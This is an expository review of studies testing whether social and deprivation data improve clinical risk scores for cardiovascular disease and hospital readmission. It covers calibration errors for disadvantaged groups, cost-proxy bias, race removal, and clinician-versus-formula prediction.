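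Several of the most influential social variables are also ambiguous. Receiving a pension mostly shows that someone is old. A disability benefit reflects illness as well as low income, and it may reveal an illness that the practice never coded. Living in rented housing with a housing benefit is better evidence of hardship, and the model predicted a higher risk for these people. It also predicted a higher risk for people whose household type was "unknown", which may reflect an unsettled life or just missing data in the register.

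Muizelaar takes the high ranking of such variables as further support for including them. But the ranking shows how heavily the model relied on each variable, not how much worse it would do without it. In *Predicting incident cardiovascular disease among African-American adults*, which followed participants in the Jackson Heart Study for ten years, social factors made up eight of the top 15 predictors, among them types of health insurance, experience of discrimination and access to good food shops. Yet adding social factors to the standard ones did not improve overall accuracy. When two variables carry the same information, a model can use either, and the one it uses will rank high even if the model would do just as well with the other.

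### A threefold risk in Baltimore

Heart disease is a hard test because the PREVENT equations already include its main medical risk factors. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* applied them to 1,998 Black and White adults in Baltimore who were free of cardiovascular disease at the start. They came from HANDLS, a cohort deliberately recruited from both above and below a poverty line. The researchers looked at each person's poverty status, education, home ownership and whether they had worked in the past month.

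Unemployment, poverty, education and home ownership all predicted cardiovascular death over ten years after adjustment for age and sex. Only unemployment still predicted it after adjustment for PREVENT risk. The results for the other three are consistent with the argument that hardship does much of its harm through blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, but the study had so few deaths that it could easily have missed a moderate remaining effect.

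Unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.39 times the rate of employed people with the same PREVENT risk. But adding employment to the equation raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A strong risk factor often raises the AUC only slightly, for the reasons given earlier. The cohort also had few cardiovascular deaths: 55, of which 53 were among people whose employment status was known.

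A gain of 0.03 would be large compared with that from PREVENT's three optional items, which together added at most 0.005. The Baltimore study could not distinguish a useful gain from chance, so its result does not prove that employment adds nothing. The confidence interval for the rate ratio runs from 1.80 to 6.40.

The 53 deaths included 40 of the 776 unemployed people (5.2%) and 13 of the 1,171 employed people (1.1%). By these counts, employment status alone would have an AUC of about 0.68, which is impressive for a yes-or-no question. Almost half of the unemployed said they were out of work because of disability or poor health, while 23% said they couldn't find a job. PREVENT contains no information on most disabling conditions, so unemployment may have predicted death largely because it indicated illness. A doctor could still use it for prediction, but finding these patients jobs might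 not lower their risk by much.

Employment could still change treatment for people near a threshold. The researchers estimated a relative risk of 2.46 for the unemployed and used it to adjust each PREVENT estimate. In a rough version of their method, with 40% of people out of work, a predicted risk of 6% becomes 9.3% for an unemployed patient and 3.8% for an employed one. Only the unemployed patient's risk exceeds the 7.5% threshold for blood pressure drugs. This example assumes that the relative risk for deaths also applies to nonfatal heart attacks and strokes, which the researchers could not check.

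Results from larger cohorts are mixed and mostly less encouraging. The Baltimore paper cites two analyses of MESA, a multi-ethnic American study of heart disease, in which individual measures of social disadvantage did not improve existing risk scores. In REGARDS, a study of stroke in Black and White Americans, one team found no benefit from several social variables, while another found that household income slightly improved the sorting of people into risk groups. Xia and colleagues (2024) pooled several diverse cohorts and found that adding social data to the equations PREVENT was designed to replace modestly improved discrimination and calibration among Black participants. Adding individual social facts to the version of PREVENT that already includes the deprivation index modestly improved calibration.

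### Admissions that the clinical model did not expect

The most favourable study also found its effect in calibration. In *Social Determinants of Health Improve Predictive Accuracy of Clinical Risk Models*, Hammond, Johnston and colleagues (2020) used a survey of 3,614 people on Medicare, linked to their insurance claims. For each outcome, they divided the number of actual events by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the model got the total right.

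For White patients, the ratios of observed to predicted events were similar whether the model used age and sex, other illnesses or social factors. For Black and Hispanic patients, the model based on age, sex and illnesses predicted too few admissions and too many deaths. For every ten cardiovascular admissions it predicted, 17 occurred. The figure was 12 for all admissions and about eight for deaths. Adding social factors brought all three ratios close to 1.

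A check on the whole sample would not have revealed this underestimate, because a regression's expected total matches the observed total in the sample it is fitted on. Black and Hispanic people made up 11% of the sample. If their expected rate of cardiovascular admissions was similar to that of White patients, overestimating White patients' admissions by about a tenth would offset an underestimate of that size. The AUC might also barely change.

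The study's Black and Hispanic group had only about 400 people, few of whom will have had a cardiovascular admission, so a ratio of 1.7 is imprecise. Hammond and colleagues also report that social factors alone did as well as illnesses or better, but they judged this by the same ratios. A model that gave everyone in a group that group's average risk would have a perfect ratio, even though it couldn't identify who would fall ill. The result is a good reason to check totals by group, but it doesn't show that a doctor could use social facts in place of diagnoses.

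Black and Hispanic patients also cost Medicare about as much as White patients, although their adjusted rate of cardiovascular admissions was 1.78 times as high. A model that used past spending to measure illness would have rated them as healthier than they were.

### Extending the HOSPITAL score

Adding social facts seems more likely to improve predictions of readmission, because much can go wrong at home in the weeks after a hospital stay. The HOSPITAL score, which researchers have tested in several countries, predicts readmission from the medical record alone. Patients get points for low haemoglobin or sodium at discharge, treatment on a cancer ward, a procedure during the stay, an urgent admission, a stay of five days or more, and earlier admissions. Earlier admissions count most, with five points for more than five in the past year. A simplified version leaves out the procedure.

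Three teams have added social information to the score, each from a different source. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 19,941 admissions to a New York teaching hospital. Of these, 15% were followed by an avoidable readmission or a death within 30 days. The team added sex, race, ethnicity, language, marital status and insurance from the patient's record, along with census-tract data such as income, crime and walkability.

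*Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions* (Obuobi, Chua and colleagues, 2021) had social data only at the census-tract level, for 37,105 admissions to the University of Chicago's hospital. *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction* (Ricket, Matheny and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,165 heart-attack patients at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Nashville, 15% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. The study used software to search 93,670 clinical notes for signs of seven problems, such as living alone or needing practical support.

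| Study | Patients | Score alone | With social data | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All | 0.66 | 0.67 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | On Medicaid | 0.70 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Aged 65 or over | 0.66 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Obese | 0.70 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Obuobi and colleagues | All | 0.735 | 0.713 | Not reported |
| Ricket and colleagues | Heart attack, total score | 0.635 | 0.669 | Yes |
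| Ricket and colleagues | Heart attack, separate items | 0.651 | 0.672 | No |

Obuobi and colleagues conclude that social data didn't help because the score already reflects disadvantage, since poorer patients are sicker and sicker patients score higher. That is hard to accept, because social variables explained only 0.2% of the variation in the score. A likelier explanation is that a patient's census tract had little to do with who returned to that hospital. About 80% of the patients were Black and 63% lived in areas of extreme poverty, so the tracts may have been too similar to help predict who would return. The result is another failure of neighbourhood data, and it leaves open what facts about the patients themselves would have added.

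In Nashville, the gain from adding notes shrank when the model made better use of clinical data. Doctors normally add up the HOSPITAL items into one total. When Ricket and colleagues let the model weight each item separately, the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.651 without any social data, and adding the notes then raised it by 0.021 instead of 0.034. Some of what the notes supplied was clinical information that had been lost when the items were combined into a total.

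The seven problems are not very social either, since they include dementia, depression, difficulty with daily tasks and medical conditions that cause it. The software's findings also partly reflected what staff were thinking about. For living alone, the useful signal was a note that left it unclear whether the patient lived alone, which the software found for 29% of the patients who came back and 12% of those who didn't. For practical support, any mention counted, whether the patient had help or lacked it. A nurse may write more about home life when she is already worried about a discharge, so the software may be partly relying on her own prediction.

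The timing of the notes is a more serious problem. They were written between the heart attack and 30 days after discharge, so some may date from the readmission itself. A note from a second stay that mentions a patient's lack of help at home would improve the model's apparent accuracy, but no one could have read it when the patient first left hospital. Until someone repeats the analysis with notes written before discharge, the gain of 0.034 is probably an upper limit.

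Zhang and colleagues avoided both difficulties by choosing their three subgroups in advance, on the theory that these patients would find it hardest to make up for bad circumstances, and by testing the models on a held-out quarter of the admissions. Predictions improved in all three subgroups, but the test group of obese patients had only about 930 admissions, and predicted readmissions still did not match observed readmissions well in any subgroup. The data also lacked income, education and occupation, so the study probably understates how much fuller social information could improve predictions.

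Even so, its patients who came back didn't seem more disadvantaged than the rest. They lived in areas with almost exactly the same median income and were slightly more likely to speak English. Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered 23% of them and 24% of the others. The study counted people who went to another hospital as not having returned, which could hide the readmissions of patients who move between emergency departments.

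### Which outcomes and patients show larger gains

Across these studies, facts about the individual patient most improved predictions of hospital admissions. The gains were between about 0.02 and 0.06 for cardiovascular admissions in New York, admissions of veterans and readmissions in Nashville. For new disease, the gain was 0.01 in the Netherlands and zero in the Jackson Heart Study. This makes sense because admission depends on more than how ill someone is. If two people have the same worsening heart failure, the one who lives alone may be more likely to be admitted than the one whose wife can drive to the pharmacy.

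The difference could also be an artefact of the models. The clinical models for admissions were weak, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.71, and two of the three studies with the largest gains either had no separate test patients or may have used notes written after the event. None of the clinical models had close to the 123 variables in Kaiser's model, which had an AUC of 0.85 for unplanned hospital stays. Nobody knows how much of a 0.03 gain would remain if social data were added to a model like Kaiser's. The New York readmission study suggests that weak models aren't the whole explanation. Its score had a lower AUC among all patients (0.66) than among those on Medicaid (0.70), yet adding social data improved predictions significantly only for the Medicaid patients.

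Older people may be another group for whom social facts matter more. Besides the patients over 65 in New York, Muizelaar cites work by Teshale and colleagues (2025) on more than 12,000 people aged 70 or over in Australia and the United States. Social contacts, living situation and education predicted cardiovascular disease at least as well as clinical measures did, particularly among women. Most people that age have at least one raised clinical reading, so such readings may be less useful for telling patients apart.

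The evidence is less clear on whether the gains are larger for ethnic minorities. The Medicare survey and the pooled analysis by Xia and colleagues suggest that they are. But in the New York education study, replacing the ZIP-code figure with the patient's own answer raised the AUC by 0.06 among White patients, 0.05 among Black patients and 0.04 among Hispanic patients.

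## How accurate the tools are for disadvantaged patients

In the Medicare survey, a model that predicted the right total number of admissions predicted too few for Black and Hispanic patients. The heart-disease calculators that doctors use every day could have the same fault, although they do well on average. *Multinational validation of the PREVENT and SCORE2 cardiovascular risk equations* (Neuen, Major and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT on 6.4 million people and SCORE2, its European counterpart, on 5.4 million, and found that both generally performed well across the regions studied. PREVENT's equation for heart attacks and strokes became the US clinical standard in March 2026, according to *Elation Health Integrates New AHA and ACC PREVENT™ Cardiovascular Risk Standard* (Pennic, 2026), so an error in its predictions for poor patients would now affect many prescriptions.

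### How underprediction becomes undertreatment

To check how accurate a model is for different social groups, researchers group past patients by income or by how deprived their area was when follow-up began. They then divide each group's observed event rate by its predicted rate, as in the Medicare survey. A ratio of 1.5 means the group had 50% more events than the model predicted.

An observed-to-predicted ratio above 1 in effect raises the treatment threshold for that group. Suppose a clinic offers a statin to patients whose predicted ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is at least 10%, and the model puts every poor patient's risk at two thirds of its true value. A poor patient then needs a true risk of 15% to be offered the drug. Among 1,000 poor patients with a true risk of 12%, the model predicts 8% for each, so none gets the statin and 120 have a heart attack or stroke within ten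 years. A drug that cut the risk by a quarter would have prevented 30 of these. The AUC among poor patients would not reveal the error, because it depends only on how the model ranks them, and the ranking stays the same.

### Cleveland's poorer neighbourhoods

Jarrod Dalton and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic ran this check on the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American calculator that PREVENT was designed to replace. Healio's *Socioeconomics may be bigger driver of atherosclerotic CVD risk than previously thought* (2017) reports that they followed 109,793 patients tested for cholesterol between 2007 and 2010, and scored each patient's neighbourhood on an index of disadvantage. The equations systematically predicted too few heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In an interview, *Cardiovascular Prediction Tool Underestimated Risk In Poor Socioeconomic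 Groups* (2017), Dalton said the predictions were accurate for affluent communities, but events in disadvantaged ones were up to two to three times as frequent as predicted.

The disadvantage index explained 32% of the variation in event rates between census tracts, compared with 10% for the equations. Neighbourhood data added almost nothing in the Duke and Kaiser studies, but those studies tested how well it helped to rank individual patients. People's risks differ far more within a neighbourhood than between neighbourhoods, so an index can show which districts will have more heart attacks and still be of little use for identifying the residents who will have them.

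### The same prediction for rich and poor in Scotland

Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, studied 15,506 Scottish adults who had no cardiovascular disease when they joined a health study between 2006 and 2011. They compared two cardiovascular risk calculators that leave out deprivation, SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations, with ASSIGN, a Scottish calculator that includes it. None of the three matched the cohort's observed rate of disease, and ASSIGN predicted about twice that rate. They therefore adjusted each calculator to match the cohort's overall rate before comparing deprivation groups.

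In the table, "most deprived" means areas in Scotland's most deprived fifth, and "least deprived" means areas in its least deprived fifth. ASSIGN's figures are higher because they include more kinds of event.

| Area | People | SCORE2 predicted | SCORE2 observed | ASSIGN predicted | ASSIGN observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 1,808 | 4.63% | 6.43% | 8.39% | 9.13% |
| Middle | 8,119 | 4.72% | 4.56% | 6.92% | 6.75% |
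| Least deprived | 4,708 | 4.72% | 3.97% | 6.45% | 6.21% |

SCORE2 gave all three groups nearly the same average risk. People in the most deprived areas were far more likely to smoke (30% compared with 9%) and had diabetes twice as often, but they were younger, and these differences seem to have cancelled out in the score. Their event rate was 1.39 times what SCORE2 predicted. The Pooled Cohort Equations did slightly worse, with a ratio of 1.44.

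By these figures, SCORE2 predicted about 33 too few events in the most deprived areas and 35 too many in the least deprived. These errors nearly cancel each other out, so they would not show up in the total.

ASSIGN came much closer. Its remaining shortfall among the most deprived was not statistically significant, but a study of only 1,808 people could easily have missed a real error of that size. Only 12% of the cohort came from the poorest areas, instead of a fifth. If those who volunteered were healthier than their neighbours, the true gap is wider.

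### Income and SCORE2 in The Hague

*SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population* (Kist, Vos and colleagues, 2023) used each household's income from the Dutch tax register, whereas Kimenai and colleagues had to rely on postcodes. It linked income to the medical records of about 155,000 people aged 40 to 70 in and around The Hague, none of whom had diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. SCORE2 has four versions for countries with different death rates. The low-risk version, which is meant for the Netherlands, predicted 5,495 cardiovascular events, but 6,966 occurred.

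| Group | Observed/predicted, men | Observed/predicted, women | C-statistic, men | C-statistic, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Lowest-income fifth | 1.54 | 1.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Highest-income fifth | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Surinamese origin | 1.92 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

SCORE2 ranked the poorest people by risk about as well as it ranked the richest, but its predictions were far too low for the poorest. Comparing C-statistics by income would have missed this error, because they measure only ranking. Part of the error affected everyone, but the ratio of observed to predicted risk was still about 1.2 times the male average among the poorest men and about 1.3 times the female average among the poorest women.

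Kist and colleagues estimated that if each subgroup used whichever of the four versions fitted it best, the share of men who met the treatment threshold would rise from 10% to 17%, and the share of women from 2% to 5%. In this cohort, that is roughly 5,200 more men and 2,400 more women, though some of them would qualify only because SCORE2 underestimated risk in the region as a whole.

Smoking status was missing from half of the patients' records, and the researchers assumed that those patients didn't smoke. If smoking is more common among poor patients, that assumption lowers their predicted risk the most and exaggerates the gap. The assumption can't fully explain the gap, because the Scottish study collected smoking status from its participants and still found a large one.

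The researchers checked only groups with at least 200 events, a common minimum for this kind of test. At the rates in The Hague, a group needs more than 3,000 people to reach that minimum. Few health systems have enough homeless patients to run the test for them, and the predictions may be worst for this group.

### Patients with several disadvantages

Some of the same researchers then tested SMART2, which predicts another heart attack, stroke or similar event in people who already have cardiovascular disease. *External validation of the SMART2 model for recurrent cardiovascular risk* (van Egeraat, van Geloven and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 15,528 patients in the Leiden and The Hague region, 2,220 of whom had another event.

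SMART2 predicted slightly too many events overall, with a ratio of observed to predicted events of 0.96. It predicted too few for patients of low socioeconomic status (1.09) and those of non-Western origin (1.16). A history of psychiatric illness alone made little difference. Among patients with more than one of these characteristics, the ratio ranged from 1.19 to 1.29, depending on the combination. Checking one characteristic at a time would therefore have missed the largest errors.

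These errors are smaller than SCORE2's and probably matter less for the decision to prescribe, because doctors already recommend preventive drugs to nearly everyone who has had a heart attack. A low estimate is more likely to affect how closely they monitor the patient, and van Egeraat and colleagues suggest monitoring these groups more intensively. SMART2 also ranked patients poorly overall, with an AUC of 0.63.

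### PREVENT when the tests are missing

Poor patients may also be the ones whose records lack a cholesterol result. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT at Duke on 127,151 patients with complete records and on a group of 406,230 that included people with missing laboratory results or vital signs. The team filled each gap with the median value for the patient's race and sex.

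PREVENT ranked patients by risk well, with a C-statistic of 0.77 for both men and women with complete records, and 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women in the larger group, which included patients with missing values. It was less reliable at estimating five-year risk. Epocrates reports that it underestimated risk more in the larger group, particularly in some socioeconomic subgroups. Filling in missing values with the median makes a patient with high but unmeasured cholesterol appear to have a typical level, which lowers their estimated risk. Duke's records also omit events treated outside its network, so the true underestimate may be larger.

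Hong and colleagues conclude that PREVENT is most useful for deciding which patients a health system should contact, which depends mainly on ranking them by risk. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) quotes their warning about "calibration disparities in disadvantaged populations". Hong and colleagues advise health systems to check calibration by subgroup and consider correcting the model before using it, especially where treatment depends on a risk threshold.

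### Calculators that include deprivation

For two decades, British doctors have used cardiovascular risk calculators that include deprivation. ASSIGN, which Scotland's health service adopted in 2006, was the first cardiovascular score to do so, according to the Right Decision Service's *What is ASSIGN*. It is meant to prioritise the people who would benefit most from prevention. England's QRISK followed in 2007. It uses the Townsend score, an area measure that combines unemployment, overcrowding, and the shares of households that don't own a car or don't own their home.

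Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built QRISK3, the current version, from the records of 7.89 million patients (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). With everything else in the model equal, a Townsend score five points higher (more deprived) multiplies the rate of cardiovascular disease by 1.47 for women and 1.18 for men, compared with about 1.15 for a systolic blood pressure 20 points higher.

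A woman with a ten-year risk of 7.5% is below the 10% at which English guidance classes a patient as high risk. If she lived in an area five points more deprived, her risk would be about 10.8%, above the threshold. A man with the same starting risk would reach only 8.8%. These figures are rough because the two multipliers apply at the study's average age, about 43, and QRISK3 weights deprivation differently at other ages.

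The Scottish data allow a similar estimate for men. When Kimenai and colleagues refitted ASSIGN to their cohort, men's rate of events rose by a factor of 1.148 with deprivation, apparently for every ten points on the Scottish index. The edges of the least and most deprived fifths are 26 points apart, enough to raise a 7.5% risk to about 10.5%.

Deprivation affects predicted risk much more in QRISK3 than in PREVENT, where the optional deprivation index changes the average 50-year-old woman's risk only slightly. QRISK3's developers had a cholesterol ratio for only about 40% of patients, so deprivation may account for some of the risk from factors that general practices hadn't measured. An American ZIP code can also cover tens of thousands of people, so an index based on it obscures differences between them.

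Including deprivation in a risk score seems to shift eligibility for treatment towards poorer patients. In the Scottish cohort, ASSIGN's average prediction was 30% higher for the most deprived group than for the least deprived, while SCORE2's was 2% lower. Kimenai and colleagues cite a modelling study in which using a score that includes deprivation would start one in seven untreated people on cholesterol-lowering drugs, but that doesn't show whether poorer patients get the prescriptions or take the tablets.

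Risk calculators can't help people who are never assessed. In *Cardiovascular (CVD) Risk Assessment*, Scotland's chief medical officer told doctors that the people at highest risk are likely to be those who can't use services as they are now organised (Smith, 2025). QRISK3's developers excluded 31,433 patients from the data used to build it because they had no Townsend score. Many of these patients had moved into newly built houses, but others were homeless.

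Smith's letter introduced a new version of ASSIGN, with deprivation data from 2020 instead of 2012 and lower overall predictions to match today's rates of disease. If Scotland had kept its threshold of 20%, 551,408 fewer people would have counted as high risk, so it cut the threshold to 10%. The choice of threshold can therefore affect the number of people treated far more than any single input. The update did not change the weight on deprivation, although that weight comes from a population studied in the 1980s.

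The deprivation input also disadvantages some poor patients. *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores* (Kimenai and Shah, 2024) supports using deprivation but warns that area measures often don't match individuals' circumstances. A woman on a low income in a wealthy postcode gets the same reduction in her score as her rich neighbours, so she may be less likely to qualify for treatment than if the calculator ignored deprivation.

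### When the model predicts cost instead of illness

Adding social data can't repair a model that predicts the wrong outcome. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known example, an American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, explain that it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because it used the cost of care to measure the need for it. The algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal this disparity.

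Suppose two men have equally severe heart failure. One sees a specialist regularly and costs his insurer $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $7,000. An algorithm that uses cost to measure health will rank the second man as healthier, even if it predicts both costs correctly. Adding income or housing data may lower his score further, because people in his position tend to cost less. The algorithm would then be worse at finding people who need help, even though it predicted cost more accurately.

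The usual calibration check wouldn't catch the problem, because predicted and observed costs would agree in both groups. To detect it, auditors have to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions or a laboratory result. Training the model to predict that kind of measure would fix the problem. Social inputs might then help by raising the scores of patients whose records understate their illness.

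### Replacing race with social measures

American developers are removing race from their formulas, which gives them another reason to use social data. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that rely on race.

The Pooled Cohort Equations had separate versions for Black and White patients. Using the White version for everyone else overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic people, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*. PREVENT does not use race, but it has the optional deprivation index as an input.

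PREVENT predicts lower risks than the old equations, so fewer people qualify for a statin, and the drop in eligibility is largest among Black patients. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that adding the deprivation index only partly offsets this difference. The index lowered non-Black patients' scores and left Black patients' scores about the same. It therefore narrowed the gap by making fewer non-Black patients eligible, which doesn't help Black patients who no longer qualify.

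Losing eligibility for treatment isn't necessarily harmful, because the old equations often overestimated risk. To judge whether PREVENT makes too few Black patients eligible, researchers need to know how many of those below the threshold go on to have a heart attack or stroke, which counts of eligible people don't measure.

The Dutch data are more direct evidence on whether income can replace ethnicity as a predictor. Among men of Surinamese origin, most of whom have South Asian ancestry, the ratio of observed to predicted events was 2.53 in the lowest income group and at least 1.88 in every other group. For men of Dutch origin, it was no higher than 1.45 in any income group. Adding income to SCORE2 would correct part of the error for Surinamese men, but their predicted risk would still be far too low, even for those who are well-off. Among Surinamese women, the ratio was as low as 1.08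 in one income group, though that estimate is imprecise.

There may be good reasons to drop race from a model and to add a deprivation index, but adding the index doesn't reliably make up for the accuracy lost by dropping race.

### Recalibrating or adding variables

Recalibration changes the probability a model assigns to each score but keeps the model's inputs and weights. A health system can do this with its own records, without social data. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) quotes researchers who recommend evaluating and calibrating such tools locally.

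Recalibrating to the whole population can't close a gap between groups, because it moves everyone's prediction in the same direction. Kimenai and colleagues found their gap even after recalibrating. In The Hague, the version of SCORE2 for moderate-risk countries predicted the total almost exactly, with a ratio of 1.02. By a rough calculation, the ratio would still be about 1.2 for the poorest men and 0.9 for the richest. At Duke, refitting PREVENT to local data improved calibration only modestly.

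A health system could instead recalibrate the model separately for each income group. Kist and colleagues propose something like this, with poorer groups using the versions of SCORE2 meant for higher-risk countries. But doctors would need to know each patient's income group, and if they had that information, developers could simply add income to the model. The model could then also give poverty more weight in some patients than in others, as QRISK3 does by age and sex. Separate recalibration is more practical for a calculator like SCORE2 because Europe has no common measure of deprivation to put into a formula, as Kimenai and Shah point out. Kist and colleagues suggest that Dutch doctors could use eligibility for housing benefit as a sign of low income.

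In studies of older calculators, adding social variables improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of patients by risk. Kimenai and colleagues cite an American study in which adding income and education to the Framingham score removed its bias against deprived people. Xia, An and colleagues (2024), in *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health*, pooled data on 26,316 people from four US studies. They found that adding area measures of education, income and employment to the Pooled Cohort Equations modestly improved calibration but did not improve ranking.

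A model can give correct probabilities and still miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another. Roy and colleagues used simulated patients to compare how many true cases a model caught and how many false alarms it raised in each group. Recalibrating the model separately for each group narrowed the differences in only 19 of 48 runs, while giving each group its own treatment threshold narrowed them in all 48. But with separate thresholds, two patients with the same real risk could get different treatment because of their income, which is hard to defend if the drug would help both equally. For a statin decision, it seems better to estimate each patient's risk accurately and use one threshold for everyone.

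### Whether adjusting for poverty makes worse outcomes look normal

Critics of adjusting for poverty object that a model which predicts bad results for poor patients makes those results seem acceptable. This is a good objection when a regulator judges hospitals by comparing each one's deaths with the number the model predicted. If poor patients die more often partly because they get worse care, a model that includes income will predict those deaths, and a hospital that neglects its poor patients will look average. Leaving income out would expose that hospital, but it would also penalise a good hospital in a poor district for deaths it couldn't have prevented.

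The objection is much weaker for a statin calculator, because patients with a higher predicted risk get more treatment. Kimenai and colleagues note that people from poorer backgrounds are less likely to receive treatments known to work. This probably causes some of their extra heart attacks, and a score that includes those heart attacks in their predicted risk helps them get statins.

A high risk score may lead to less care. Roy and colleagues describe how a high score from a model that predicts death in hospital can prompt doctors to discuss the aims of treatment with the family too early. If such a model raised patients' scores because they were poor, doctors might give up on them sooner. Developers therefore need to know what clinicians will do with a high score before deciding whether to include income.

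Even a correct score does not change what causes the extra risk. Dalton suggested that the risk might come from lead, polluted air, chronic stress, or a lack of healthy food and safe places to exercise. He and his colleagues called for better calculators and for action on neighbourhood conditions.

### Leaving the adjustment to the doctor

Van Egeraat and colleagues propose an easier solution, in which clinicians take social, ethnic and psychiatric factors into account when they interpret a risk estimate. Australia's national calculator includes a version of this. It fills in deprivation from the patient's postcode, and the doctor can change the entry to fit what they know about the patient, according to Healthed's *New CVD risk calculator is out*. That would help the woman on a low income in a wealthy postcode if her doctor knew about her income.

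In an editorial on the Cleveland study, quoted by Healio, Sandro Galea and Katherine Keyes argued that even clinicians who understand a model's limits may struggle to allow for them unaided when they have a "neat percentage risk" in front of them.

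## Clinicians' predictions compared with scores

Van Egeraat and colleagues propose that doctors adjust a risk estimate for what they know about the patient. This works only if the adjustments make the estimate more accurate, which psychologists have doubted since 1954, when Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared forecasts that clinicians made by weighing the facts about a person mentally with forecasts from a formula that combined the facts by a fixed rule. He reviewed about 20 studies in which both used the same information to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and found that the clinicians never did better than the formula.

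The usual explanation is that formulas are more consistent. A formula gives a low haemoglobin the same weight every time, while a doctor may weigh it differently at the end of a night shift, or just after a patient with similar results has died. Doctors also rarely find out whether their predictions came true, so they have little chance to improve.

In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had extra information, such as an interview, and found no evidence that they predicted better than formulas. This counts against the defence of clinical judgement that doctors know things a formula leaves out. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did clearly better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about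 equally well in 65.

The formulas' advantage was larger when the evidence included an interview, perhaps because a vivid conversation distracts clinicians from duller but more useful facts. But extra information can help, although it usually didn't: in all eight studies that favoured clinicians, they had more data than the formula, and this was the only consistent feature of those studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and again found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

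This research is about how people combine facts and provides much less evidence on how well they collect them. A nurse may be the only person who can see that a patient is confused about his tablets, but a formula may still estimate more accurately how much that confusion adds to his risk. A hospital could use both by asking the nurse to record what she sees and entering it into the model.

### Broken legs and unstable housing

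Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to recognise and means he almost certainly will not go.

Some social facts can justify overriding a risk score. A patient who lost his flat this morning can't safely be discharged this afternoon with an oxygen machine that needs a power socket, whatever his readmission score. Most hardship is harder to recognise and less decisive, and a doctor who overrides the score because of it can easily do more harm than good.

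In the invented clinic, 8,000 patients go untreated under the emergency-visit model. Of these, 800 have unstable housing and a true risk of 15%, and 7,200 have stable housing and a risk of 5%. Suppose a doctor prescribes the preventive drug to everyone in this group she believes to be unstably housed. She recognises half of the 800 and wrongly suspects 5% of the 7,200. She then treats 400 + 360 = 760 extra people, of whom 60 + 18 = 78 would have a heart attack or stroke. Their average risk is 10.3%, just over the clinic's 10% threshold.

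If she wrongly suspects 10% of the stably housed patients instead of 5%, she treats 1,120 extra people with an average risk of 8.6%, and the clinic would do better to forbid her overrides. She is still right about nine in ten of the stably housed patients, but they outnumber the unstably housed nine to one, so the harm from her mistakes outweighs the benefit of her correct overrides. Defenders of formulas have long warned that clinicians see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overriding the formula.

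### Two comparisons with the LACE index

Hospitals often predict readmission with the LACE index, which scores patients from 0 to 19 on length of stay, how urgent the admission was, other illnesses, and emergency visits in the past six months. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) compared the index with predictions by staff at a US teaching hospital. Around the day of discharge, senior physicians, residents (doctors in training) and nurses estimated each patient's chance of being readmitted within 30 days. Of the 359 patients, 78 (22%) were readmitted.

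In *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, Walji, McIsaac and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with 21 family doctors at three practices in Toronto. The doctors read the hospital's discharge summary for each of their patients and rated the risk of readmission as low, medium or high. The study covered 217 discharges, and 32 of the patients (15%) returned within 30 days.

| Setting | Predictor | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
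|---|---|---|---|
| US teaching hospital | Senior physicians | 0.689 | 0.603–0.776 |
| US teaching hospital | Residents | 0.641 | 0.543–0.739 |
| US teaching hospital | Nurses | 0.628 | 0.540–0.716 |
| US teaching hospital | LACE | 0.620 | 0.521–0.718 |
| Toronto practices | Family doctors | 0.57 | 0.46–0.68 |
| Toronto practices | LACE | 0.65 | 0.55–0.76 |

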